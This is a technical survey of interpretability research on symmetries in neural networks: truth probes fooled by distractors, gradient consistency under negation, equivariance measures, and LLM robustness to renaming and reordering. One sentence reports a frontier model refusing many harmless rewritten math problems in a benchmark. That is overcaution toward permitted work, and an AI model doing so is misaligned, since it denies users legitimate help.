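The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

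By a second theorem, any existing probe can be converted into one that always answers h and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from h, the new probe's two outputs are 1 minus the original values. The loss stays the same provided its second term treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, and Farquhar and colleagues correct the term so that it does.

The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute every h from the activations or that training would find such a probe. The feature a probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added distractors and checked which features the probes learned.

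The experiments used the language model Chinchilla-70B and pairs of prompts, one calling a film review positive and the other calling it negative. On ordinary prompts, the probes identified the sentiment well. Then the experimenters added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, distinguished the two words perfectly. In another version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

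Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature simpler than Alice's beliefs would produce the same result, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. This feature resembles the match between city and country. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the probes missed the sentiment than that they found a simulated person's beliefs.

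In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers for texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

### Removing the distractors

"Banana" may not cancel when CCS takes the difference between the two texts of a pair, even though it appears in both. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "banana" and "positive" is present. This combined feature is present only in the negative text for a prompt with "Banana", and only in the positive text for a prompt with "Shed". A probe that detects it therefore satisfies the negation rule but sorts the prompts by their last word.

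Their remedy has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the information about which answer is correct.
2. Group similar averages into clusters, so that the "Banana" prompts separate from the "Shed" prompts.
3. Normalize the activations within each cluster before training the probe.

The table shows accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B, a smaller model than Chinchilla:

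| Distractor | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The method helps against distractors that divide the prompts into clusters. But it doesn't remove the problem the theorems describe, because the loss still can't distinguish truth from any other feature that reverses within a pair.

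Cluster normalization also didn't help when Laurito and colleagues varied the instructions. CCS had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain question about whether an answer was true, and 0.76 when a description of a careful professor came first. With cluster normalization, the figures were 0.65 and 0.76. The instructions didn't change which answers were true, so a probe that tracked the model's knowledge should have scored about the same with both. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a prompt can lead the model to simulate a person who knows more or less than the model does, and their method can't separate simulated knowledge from the model's own.

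They also found that distractors had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes, and the experiment about companies did not replicate on any of the three models they tried. How easily a distractor misleads a probe therefore seems to vary between models.

### Negation and parameter updates

The tests so far keep the model's parameters fixed. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) ask in *Dynamics Reveals Structure* what negation requires when training changes the parameters. If an update makes a model more confident that Ann is Bea's parent, it should also make it less confident that Ann is not Bea's parent. Some methods for editing a model's knowledge assume that one small update will carry over to related statements in this way.

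Let s(q) be the model's score for a statement q, and let u(q) be its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each parameter. For a small update d, the score changes by approximately u(q) · d. Chang and colleagues require related statements to change together for every possible small update, which gives

u(not q) = −u(q), u(reverse of q) = u(q).

The reverse of "Ann is Bea's parent" is "Bea is Ann's child", which has the same truth value. Negation and reversal together produce an orbit of four statements. Chang and colleagues also require the gradients of different orbits to be linearly independent, so that an update can change one fact without affecting the others.

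Renaming the people should not change how negation works. From this symmetry and the requirements above, Chang and colleagues prove that the gradients must split into products of one part for the pair of people and one part for the relation. Negation flips the sign of the relation part. Reversal must leave each product unchanged, so its two parts must either both stay the same or both change sign. These conditions are strict but consistent with one another.

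The contradiction comes from "and", which a model needs for multi-step inference. For example, "Ann's mother lives in Paris" follows from "Ann's mother is Bea" and "Bea lives in Paris". Chang and colleagues assume that the gradients of two statements determine the gradient of their conjunction, and that this rule preserves linear relations: if some weighted sum of gradients is zero, it stays zero after the same statement is joined to each term with "and". It follows that a function F, linear in each of its two inputs, gives

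u(p and q) = F(u(p), u(q)).

Since "p and p" means the same as p, F(u, u) = u, where u is short for u(p). The same holds for "not p", whose gradient is −u, so F(−u, −u) = −u. But F is linear in each input, so the two minus signs cancel and F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Therefore u = −u, so u = 0. Every gradient would have to be zero, and no small update could change any score. This last step uses negation and conjunction, but not renaming or reversal.

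The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about linear relations, which is hard to accept. The gradients of p and "not p" add up to zero, so under this assumption the gradients of "p and q" and "not p and q" must too. Any update that lowers the score of one would then raise the score of the other by the same amount. But suppose p is "Ann lives in Paris" and q is "Bob lives in Rome". A model updated on the fact that Bob has left Rome should give both conjunctions lower scores. The theorem therefore rules out a kind of propagation that a consistent reasoner would not want.

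Chang and colleagues describe their requirements as deliberately strict. The result applies to updates small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and to guarantees that must hold in every direction. It doesn't rule out propagation along carefully chosen directions, or through larger updates that change the gradients. It also leaves open whether a model with fixed parameters can represent negation and conjunction consistently, so it isn't evidence against truth directions in the activations.

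Testing the requirement for negation alone does not require the disputed assumption. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients of facts with those of their negations in Qwen3 and Olmo3 language models, using the parameters of the last layer and the output. The cosine similarity should have been −1, but it was about 0.85. A small update that makes a fact more likely will therefore often make its negation more likely too. The requirement fails in these models, but the measurement does not show why, because sentences that share nearly all their words might have similar gradients for several reasons.

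## In-context classification: symmetries hidden by the network's coordinates

A network can satisfy a symmetry exactly while storing its intermediate results in coordinates that hide it. Someone who tests the activations for that symmetry but assumes the wrong coordinates will reject a correct explanation. Similarly, truth probes are hard to interpret partly because the direction that separates true from false statements depends on the layer and the prompt.

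### A symmetric update in rotated coordinates

Suppose that a network holds two numbers and that each layer should treat them alike. One step that does so is

(x₁, x₂) → (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂).

Exchanging the inputs exchanges the outputs: (3, 1) becomes (7, 5), and (1, 3) becomes (5, 7). Now suppose that the network stores the sum and the difference of the numbers instead:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ − x₁.

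Apart from a change of scale, these are the original coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. In them, the same step is

(h₁, h₂) → (3h₁, h₂).

The layer now seems to triple one number and ignore the other. For the input (3, 1), the stored values after the step are (12, −2). A tester who expects the exchange to swap the stored values will predict (−2, 12) for the input (1, 3), but the network holds (12, 2). The correct rule is that the exchange leaves h₁ alone and reverses the sign of h₂. In general, if a matrix R converts x into the stored values and P exchanges the inputs, then

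v(gx) = RPR⁻¹v(x).

The tester needs R to work out this rule, and the network's outputs don't reveal it.

Trained networks do differ in this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine small language models of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, but fitting a single rotation between the two models nearly restored the usual quality. Coordinates can also rotate from layer to layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that in the earlier layers of a 12-layer transformer, a rotation fitted to activations in general predicted how concept representations moved between layers, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.93.

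Layers can't have independent coordinates, however, because they all add to the same residual stream. *ARO* (2026) points out that rotating the stream leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged only if the embeddings, every layer and the output use the same rotation. If the coordinates rotate with depth, the layers' outputs must be causing the rotation.

### Enforcing the symmetry at every layer

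Lutz and colleagues studied small transformers that classify points in context. In the main setting, each prompt contains 64 examples, each with 7 features and one of 3 labels, and a new point to classify, called the query. Each prompt has its own randomly drawn direction for each class, and a point belongs to the class whose direction it is most aligned with. The networks aren't given these directions. They have only attention layers, with one head each, and are about as accurate as standard linear classifiers.

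The task has the two symmetries from the first section, reordering the examples and renaming the classes. It also has a third, because reordering the features in the same way in every example and in the query leaves the answer unchanged. The network's design guarantees only the symmetry for examples, because its attention layers receive no information about their order. The weights of an ordinary trained network show little visible structure.

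To make the weights readable, Lutz and colleagues trained a second network with a constraint. Each token is a list of 10 numbers, 7 for the features and 3 for the label. At every layer, on every training pass, a fresh random permutation P reorders the features among themselves and the label entries among themselves. The attention layer runs on the reordered numbers, and the inverse permutation restores the order before the result enters the residual stream:

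Z → Z + Attention(ZP)P⁻¹.

The permutation is redrawn on each pass because training could compensate for a fixed one. If P always exchanged features 1 and 2, training would exchange the corresponding weights, and the layer would compute the same function as before. In the two-number example with fresh permutations, the step (3h₁, h₂) would triple a different number from one pass to the next, while the step (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂) gives the same result in either order. Training therefore favors weights that produce the second kind of step. By the end of training, the permutations make almost no difference, and Lutz and colleagues leave them out when they use the network.

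The constraint itself accounts for much of the resulting order, because a 10-by-10 matrix that these permutations leave unchanged has only six free numbers instead of 100. The further reduction to two per matrix is a finding about the network, since training left three of the six near zero and made one a fixed multiple of another.

### The extracted rule

With so few numbers left, the whole computation can be written down. For points i and j with features x and labels y, each layer computes

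aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(α xᵢ·xⱼ + γ yᵢ·yⱼ)

xᵢ → xᵢ + α′ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

yᵢ → yᵢ + γ′ Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ.

The sums run over the examples, the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i, and the formulas for the weights and the updates use labels with their average over the classes subtracted. The four constants differ from layer to layer. Each layer thus adds to every point a weighted average of the examples that resemble it in features and label. The query starts with a label of zeros, so at first only its features determine which examples influence it. As its label entry for one class grows larger than the others, examples of that class gain weight. The query's final label entries are the network's class scores.

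Reordering the features doesn't change the dot products, so the rule has the required symmetry. Rotating the features doesn't change them either, so the rule also has a rotational symmetry. The task shares this symmetry because all directions are equally likely, but the training did not enforce it. An ordinary network that runs this rule should give the same answer when all the points in a prompt are rotated together.

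A widely held alternative account is that transformers learn from examples in the prompt by simulating gradient descent, with each layer improving a classifier while the examples' features stay fixed. Gradient descent on a linear classifier also respects all three task symmetries, so distinguishing the two accounts requires looking at the trained weights. Fixed features require α′ = 0, which the constraint would have allowed, but the trained networks update features and labels together. This is good evidence against gradient descent over fixed features in the constrained networks. It has less bearing on linear regression, where researchers developed much of the case for gradient descent.

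Lutz and colleagues also prove that the rule can classify correctly. When label agreement dominates the weights, the classes move further apart at every layer. The rule also draws the query to its correct class if α is large enough, the query is more aligned with every example of that class than with any other example, and the examples are similarly well separated. Random data with 64 examples will rarely meet the last two conditions, so the theorem does not explain the networks' accuracy on the main task.

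The rule also predicts that adding unlabeled points to the prompt should improve accuracy, because they show where the clusters lie. Lutz and colleagues trained transformers on prompts with 8 labeled examples and a varying number of unlabeled ones, with the classes moved slightly apart. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as the number of unlabeled points grew to 120. When random noise replaced the unlabeled points, the advantage over a linear classifier disappeared. A method that only fits a classifier to the labeled examples could not have gained from unlabeled points, but any method that exploits clusters could, so the result supports the general idea that the model uses clusters more than it supports the rule's exact formulas.

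Constrained networks developed the same weight pattern when 30% of the labels were wrong and when the nearest of several centers determined the correct class. But the rule failed on two interleaved spirals, where Lutz and colleagues found no constants that reliably separated the classes. If an ordinary transformer of this design learned to classify the spirals, it would have to use a different method.

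### Whether the ordinary network takes the same steps

All of this describes the constrained network. To connect it to the ordinary one, Lutz and colleagues compared their behavior:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class over 10,000 tasks, averaged over five training runs of each network | R² above 0.98 |
| Response of the logits to small changes in the query | rank correlation above 0.95 |
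| Influence of each example on the logits | rank correlation about 0.8 |
| The same two response measures for one network on different prompts | near 0 |
| Outputs of the extracted rule and the ordinary network | R² about 0.9 |

On the response measures, an ordinary and a constrained network agreed about as well as two ordinary networks from different training runs.

The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over five runs removes each network's peculiarities, including those of its mechanism. The control with different prompts shows that the response measures don't give high scores to everything, but not that they would distinguish two algorithms that solve the same task. The natural control for that would be the response pattern of another good classifier, such as one fitted by gradient descent.

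More fundamentally, the two response measures are derivatives of the outputs, so they can't distinguish networks that compute the same function by different steps, like the lookup table and the shared rule for modular addition. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives another such pair, a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain. In small trained networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that reproduced the same behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. In general, a more readable stand-in for a model may copy its behavior without sharing its mechanism, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the proxy fidelity problem.

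Lutz and colleagues answer that the constraint removes only arbitrary coordinate choices. Their design makes this doubtful, because the features enter the residual stream directly, without a learned embedding, and each layer adds to them. A layer's update can be in rotated coordinates, but the original features remain in the sum, unrotated. Hidden coordinates can therefore only partly explain why the ordinary weights look disordered. Real asymmetries that hardly affect the output may explain the rest, in which case the ordinary network follows the rule only approximately.

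The attention weights allow a more direct test because they don't depend on the coordinates. The rule implies that reordering the features leaves every aᵢⱼ unchanged in every layer, and it also specifies their values. If reordering substantially changed the ordinary network's attention weights, the rule would be wrong about the network's steps, even if the outputs agreed.

Another approach is to exchange parts of the two networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, AlexNet. The hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images when the layers were joined directly. Adding a fitted linear layer at the join reduced the error to between 43% and 46% when the join came after any of the first four convolutional layers, compared with 43% for AlexNet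 itself. The two networks had learned largely interchangeable representations in different coordinates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses similar links during training, connecting a readable model to an existing one with linear "bridges" and rewarding good performance on paths that mix layers from both. A similar link between the ordinary and the constrained classifier would be much stronger evidence that they share steps than matching outputs are.

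Testing both networks on unfamiliar data would also help. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of a model can match the original on ordinary data but diverge from it on other data, often generalizing worse.

### Measuring equivariance in unknown coordinates

If no explanation supplies the internal rule r(g), a researcher can still ask whether the activations follow some rule. Lenc and Vedaldi tried to fit a simple map M such that v(gx) ≈ Mv(x) for all images. AlexNet misclassified about 75% of images flipped upside down. A map fitted after the first convolutional layer brought the error back to 43%, the rate for normal images. With a map after the fifth layer, the error was 51%.

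A good fit on new images shows that a rule of the chosen kind holds approximately. A poor fit may mean that the rule is of another kind or that the fitting failed. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the method covers only affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), needs an optimization for every layer and is hard to interpret. The accuracy of the fit can also be misleading. From AlexNet's third layer on, the maps that best reproduced its activations preserved its classifications less well than maps trained to preserve them.

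For continuous transformations, such as rotations, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting. They rotate the input by a small angle t, undo the expected effect on the output, and measure how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [r(t)⁻¹f(g(t)x)] at t = 0.

If this measure is zero for every input and every basic direction of change, and small steps can build up every transformation in the group, the function is exactly equivariant. A sample of images gives only an estimate of it. The measure's main advantage is that the chain rule lets us divide a network's total error among its layers. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error in image classifiers to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false coarse patterns. Among 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant to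 small shifts, and convolutional networks had no clear advantage over other designs of equal accuracy.

The method requires the researcher to specify r(t), which hidden coordinates conceal. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to point-cloud networks with an incorrect assumption about the output, it gave the worst score to a network that was rotation-equivariant by construction and the best to an untrained network whose output hardly varied. The method also works only for changes that can be made arbitrarily small, so for the in-context classifier it could test rotations of the features but not a renaming of the classes.

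Schlesinger and colleagues' own tests do not require r(g). The first, the information-based measure from the first section, uses normalized mutual information, which is 1 when two quantities determine each other, so any lower value rules out exact equivariance. For the Sobel-X filter on tiny images, it was 1 for a half turn, even though the half turn flips the output's sign, and 0.20 for a quarter turn. A value below 1 rules out equivariance under any invertible rule, but the test needs the full distribution of activations, which is infeasible to obtain for large networks.

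The second test, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is practical for large networks. It compares similarities between inputs. Let K be the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation, and let K′ be the same table for the transformed inputs. Then

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so if r(g) is one of these, CKA must be 1. In the two-number example, the exchange turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁, −h₂), a reflection, and the representation passes although the tester knows nothing about R.

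CKA can be low even when a representation is equivariant, if its coordinates are stretched. Suppose the network stores (x₁, 10x₂). Exchanging the inputs gives (x₂, 10x₁), an exact linear function of the stored values. Yet if x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, CKA is only about 0.02. In a milder case, Schlesinger and colleagues found that adding squared values to an exactly equivariant representation lowered CKA to 0.74. A related measure in *SEIS* (2026) allows any linear change of basis in principle, but Schlesinger and colleagues found that it misses equivariance when a rotation also mixes the network's channels (its parallel feature maps).

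CKA can also fail to detect damage. When Schlesinger and colleagues discarded pixels from the feature maps of a rotation-equivariant network, its true equivariance error rose from 0.13 to 0.22, while CKA stayed at 0.999. Discarding the pixels changed every activation slightly but hardly affected the similarities between them. Even a score of 1 shows only that some rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift and a change of scale, relates the two sets of activations, so an explanation could still specify the wrong r(g).

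## Renaming and reordering in large language models: when a failure points to a shortcut

The correct answer to a word problem stays the same when the people in it are renamed, "$5" is written as "5 dollars" or the answer options are reordered. Language models often give a different answer after such changes. They may be relying on a shortcut feature, but there are several other possible explanations, and how often the answer changes doesn't show which one is right.

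### Similar failures in three models

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the internal causes of such failures. They altered 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, replacing the characters' names in 341 and changing the number format in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each set to always choose the most probable next token. The table shows how often each model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

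| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs | Failures that patching reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5.0%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

For the last column, Han and colleagues took the first 60 failures of each model. They ran the altered problem while patching in activations from the original at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. They also ablated the attention or the MLP block of a single layer. In Mistral, ablating attention restored the right answer in 27 of the 60 failures, and ablating MLP blocks did so in 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 for attention and 29 for MLP blocks.

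Llama and Qwen had violation rates within five percentage points of each other, but the same patching affected them very differently. This is good evidence that similar failures can have different internal causes. Han and colleagues conclude that the failures run through a narrow pathway in Llama and are spread across many components in the other two models.

That conclusion is less secure. If a new name has as many tokens as the old one, patching all the changed tokens before the first layer restores the original problem, and the right answer has to return, so it is surprising that patching never worked in Qwen. The patches may have been applied after the new name had already influenced other tokens. The two texts may also have been misaligned, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can differ in number of tokens.

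Llama's high recovery rate is ambiguous too. For each failure, ablating attention restored the right answer at almost six layers on average. If ablation works at so many layers, the right and wrong answers may have been nearly tied. Adding a fixed correction to the activations repaired only 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's, so a single removable feature probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

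The violation rates count only answers that changed from right to wrong. Without knowing how many changed from wrong to right, we can't tell whether the new wording made the problems harder or only changed which ones the model solved. Mistral's 63.1% is also oddly high for a change of format. Some of it could come from the grading, for example if the checking program rejects an answer with "dollars" after the number.

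### Results for frontier models

Stronger models break these symmetries much less often. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a law school admission test affected 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, compared with 25% to 30% for small models.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harsher changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They rewrote competition math problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backward or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, while the average accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the rewritten problems. Refusals lower a model's score, but they are not evidence that it uses a shortcut to solve math problems.

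Some frontier models still lose accuracy when questions are altered. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can predict what a program does. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on the original questions, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 percentage points on altered versions, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. When *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented five options in random order, Claude chose the first one in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, slightly more than the 20% expected without a position bias.

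High accuracy limits what these tests can detect, because a model that is always right passes them. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment on four models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A bias that is undetectable on easy tasks may show up on harder ones. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that models became more sensitive to option order as the number of options grew and as decisions took more steps.

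### Rival causes of a broken symmetry

A changed answer can have at least five causes:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut feature | Particular versions fail in a predictable direction | Change only that feature |
| Random variation | No stable pattern | Run the same prompt again |
| Rare tokens or odd spelling | Failures follow the unusual words | Exchange two equally rare names |
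| Knowledge about a named entity | Answers lean toward remembered facts | Use invented names |
| The change was not a symmetry | The correct answers differ | Solve both versions independently |

The small models' changed answers in the LSAT experiment seem to be random variation. Shuffling the answer choices turned about as many right answers into wrong ones as the reverse, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* attributes to chance rather than position. The balance alone doesn't establish this, because shuffling moves correct answers into the first position as often as out of it, so a model that always chose option A would show the same balance. The models' lack of a significant preference for any letter is better evidence.

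Running the same prompt repeatedly measures random variation, but it can't replace changing the prompt. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove this in *Test-Time Symmetrization* by constructing two models that respond identically to the original prompt but differently to its rewritings. A tester can't tell which model they have from answers to the original prompt, no matter how many they collect.

Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B to count the connections in networks of 24 points. A majority vote over 16 answers to the same description was right 83% of the time, but a vote over answers to 16 descriptions of the same network with the points renumbered was right 100% of the time. Many of the errors therefore depended on the particular description, and repeated sampling did not remove them.

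Unusual tokens are another possible cause. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors reduced the accuracy of the older model GPT-4o from 90% to 70% on 100 GSM8K problems, even with step-by-step reasoning. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, so the model may misread the problem before it does any arithmetic.

Sometimes a change intended as a symmetry altered the task. When Tahmasebi and Weber had another model reword the network descriptions, the new text still described the same network in 88% of cases for networks with 12 points, but only 67% for networks with 24.

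### Stored knowledge about names

Names can also lead a model to recall facts from training. Suppose a model has to answer "Who is the CEO of P&G?" from passages that mention the company but not its CEO. It should say that the passages don't contain the answer, but it may instead give a name from memory.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, detect such answers by replacing names. They replace every person, organization, place and date in the question and the passages with an invented one of the same type, always using the same replacement for the same entity. They then translate the model's new answer back and compare it with the original:

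agreement = 1 if π⁻¹(answer to the renamed text) = original answer, and 0 otherwise.

Here π is the list of replacements and π⁻¹ reverses it. The score is the average over three sets of invented names. If the model takes the CEO's name from the passage, its answer changes with the passage, and applying π⁻¹ recovers the original answer. If the model instead relies on remembering the name, it can't do so when the company is invented.

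The table shows how often GPT-5.1's translated answers agreed with its original ones:

| Replacement | Passage supports the answer | Passage doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name of the same type | 80.4% | 21.5% |
| Real name of the same type | 68.7% | 47.5% |
| Different wording for the same entity | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Invented names best distinguish answers that the passage supports from those it doesn't. Real names work less well, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the names' existing associations. Rewording leaves the entity recognizable, so the violation rate is about 20% whether or not the passage supports the answer.

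Nguyen and colleagues also recorded the ten tokens to which Mistral-Small-24B assigned the highest probability when it was given only the question, then estimated the probability of those tokens at each layer. Invented names lowered these probabilities across the layers. This supports the idea that familiar names activate stored associations, although it doesn't show that those associations caused the changed answers.

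One example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure points to a shortcut. A passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question asks for his position in his final season. The model answered "winger". When invented names replaced Bale's, it answered "winger" once and said twice that there was no information. The word is in the passage, so the model didn't need to remember it. The famous name may only have made the model more willing to guess.

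The score can also be used to decide when a model should not answer. On 200 unanswerable questions, the score-based method declined to answer 71% of the time, while two existing checks declined 9% and 11% of the time. That comparison is unfair because Nguyen and colleagues had selected questions on which those two checks favored answering. Among the methods not used in the selection, the best declined 31% of the time. On two benchmarks of answerable questions, the score-based method declined less than 3% of the time.

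The answers disagreed about 20% of the time even when the passage supported the answer, so a single violation doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Comparing the answers to the invented versions would help identify the cause. If those answers agree with each other but not with the original answer, the real name is the likely cause. If they also disagree with each other, random variation or an ambiguous passage is more likely.

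### Testing for a particular shortcut

To attribute a broken symmetry to a shortcut, a tester needs a prediction that the rival causes don't share. One procedure is:

1. State which feature the model uses and how the feature determines the answer.
2. Work out what this rule would answer on every member of the orbit, including which wrong answer it would give.
3. Compare this pattern with the model's answers, and run the same prompts again to see how often random variation would produce the pattern.
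4. Change the feature inside the model without changing the text, and check whether the asymmetry disappears.

A question in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) illustrates the second step. Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. If the model always chooses the first option, it should give all four answers as each option is moved into first place in turn. The model did give all four, and it was right only when "heat" came first.

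The model seems to combine some knowledge of the answer with a preference for the first option. In the three orders that it got wrong, "heat" still received 32% to 44% of the probability and the first option received the rest. A rule based only on position would not favor "heat" over the two remaining options. This is a single question chosen as an illustration, so the third step would need many more questions.

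The first option is also labeled A, so the preference could be for the letter rather than the position. Changing the labels separates the two. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the label on legal questions. It also found that models could often identify the correct option without seeing the question. Reordering doesn't detect that shortcut because the clue moves with the option, just as shuffling didn't expose the position-matching shortcut in the binding experiments.

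The direction of the errors helps to identify their cause, as it did with the truth probes that ranked negated statements backward. Unfamiliar tokens might cause just as many wrong answers, but we would have no reason to expect those answers to follow whatever comes first.

The fourth step needs a control. Llama's failures in *Fragile Reasoning* often disappeared after ablations in several layers, so a restored answer is weak evidence that an experimenter has found the cause. The intended change should work better than random changes of the same size and should leave unrelated answers unchanged. The evidence is stronger still if patching in a signal for the second position makes the model favor the second option.

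### When a shorter rule must break an invariance

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some shortcuts must break an invariance. Let x be a full text and Π(x) the part that determines the correct answer. Extracting that part a second time changes nothing, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). The length of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it in some fixed language.

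Suppose the model has learned a rule f that answers every training example correctly, and that

length of f < length of the shortest rule that reads only Π(x) and also fits the training examples.

Then there is a training example x for which

f(Π(x)) ≠ f(x).

The model answers correctly when given the full text but incorrectly when given only the relevant part. For example, a training text might ask for 3 + 4 and happen to contain the number 7 elsewhere. Copying the 7 can be a shorter rule than addition, but it fails when the text contains only "3 + 4".

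The proof is by contradiction. If f gave the same answer to Π(x) as to x for every training example, f would answer every training example correctly from the relevant part alone. That would make f a fitting rule of the second kind, which is impossible because f is shorter than the shortest such rule.

The theorem also covers reordering, because Π can be any operation that has no further effect when repeated, such as sorting the options alphabetically. If a rule is shorter than every rule that fits the training questions with sorted options, then sorting the options must change its answer to at least one of those questions.

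The conditions are restrictive:

- The rule must fit every training example, and the correct answer must depend only on Π(x).
- The rule must be strictly shorter than every fitting rule that reads only Π(x). A shortcut that uses nothing but the relevant part can escape, because it may itself be the shortest such rule.
- The training data must not already contain Π(x) for every x. If they do, f has to answer those inputs correctly too, and the required difference in length can't exist.

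The theorem guarantees at least one failure but doesn't give a violation rate. Its converse is false, since Yang and colleagues show that a model can break the invariance without having found a shorter rule. Nobody knows how to measure the two lengths for a large language model.

Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data of small transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions. In each of six versions, a feature of the written-out calculation always agreed with the correct answer during training but not in the final test. Transformers that read the whole calculation scored at least 99.7% on data like the training data but 0.3% to 14.7% on the final test. Transformers that saw only the current subproblem scored at least 86% on the final test.

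The wrong answers show what the shortcut is. The transformers that read the whole calculation gave the answer that the planted feature indicated in 70% to 99% of test cases.

### Too much invariance

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the answer should change. For example, "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" can't both describe the same picture. Yet models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image, choose between such captions with close to chance accuracy.

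In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that some scoring methods must give the same score to two captions that differ only in the exchange of two nouns. The proof assumes that each word is encoded without its context. If the score depends only on how well each separate word matches the image, the captions tie because they contain the same words. Adding relations between parts of the image doesn't help if those relations are symmetric, as distance is, since the cup is as far from the plate as the plate is from the cup. Under these conditions, further training of the encoder can't break the tie.

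CLIP's usual score falls outside the theorem because CLIP encodes the caption as a whole. Its scores for the two captions did differ, but on one left/right test it chose the correct caption only 49.6% of the time. To find out whether the image features lacked the information, Li and colleagues estimated the average position of each object from the same features and calculated

D = e · (c₁ − c₂).

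Here c₁ and c₂ are the positions of the first and second object in the caption, and e points in the direction the caption describes. Exchanging the objects reverses the sign of D. This score was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for captions paired with unrelated images. The features therefore contain the direction, and the failure arises when CLIP compares them with the caption.

Models may also keep their answers after losing the information they need. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, then removed all the nouns. Removing nouns destroys information, so it is not a task symmetry, and a model that uses the full meaning should do much worse.

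Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their accuracy above chance on MNLI, a widely used benchmark, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark designed to remove superficial clues.

The models might have memorized MNLI or might be using clues that remain without the nouns. To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a set of new items that the models could not have seen. Some followed MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictory sentences. The table shows how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept:

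| Words left in the sentences | MNLI style | Clues avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
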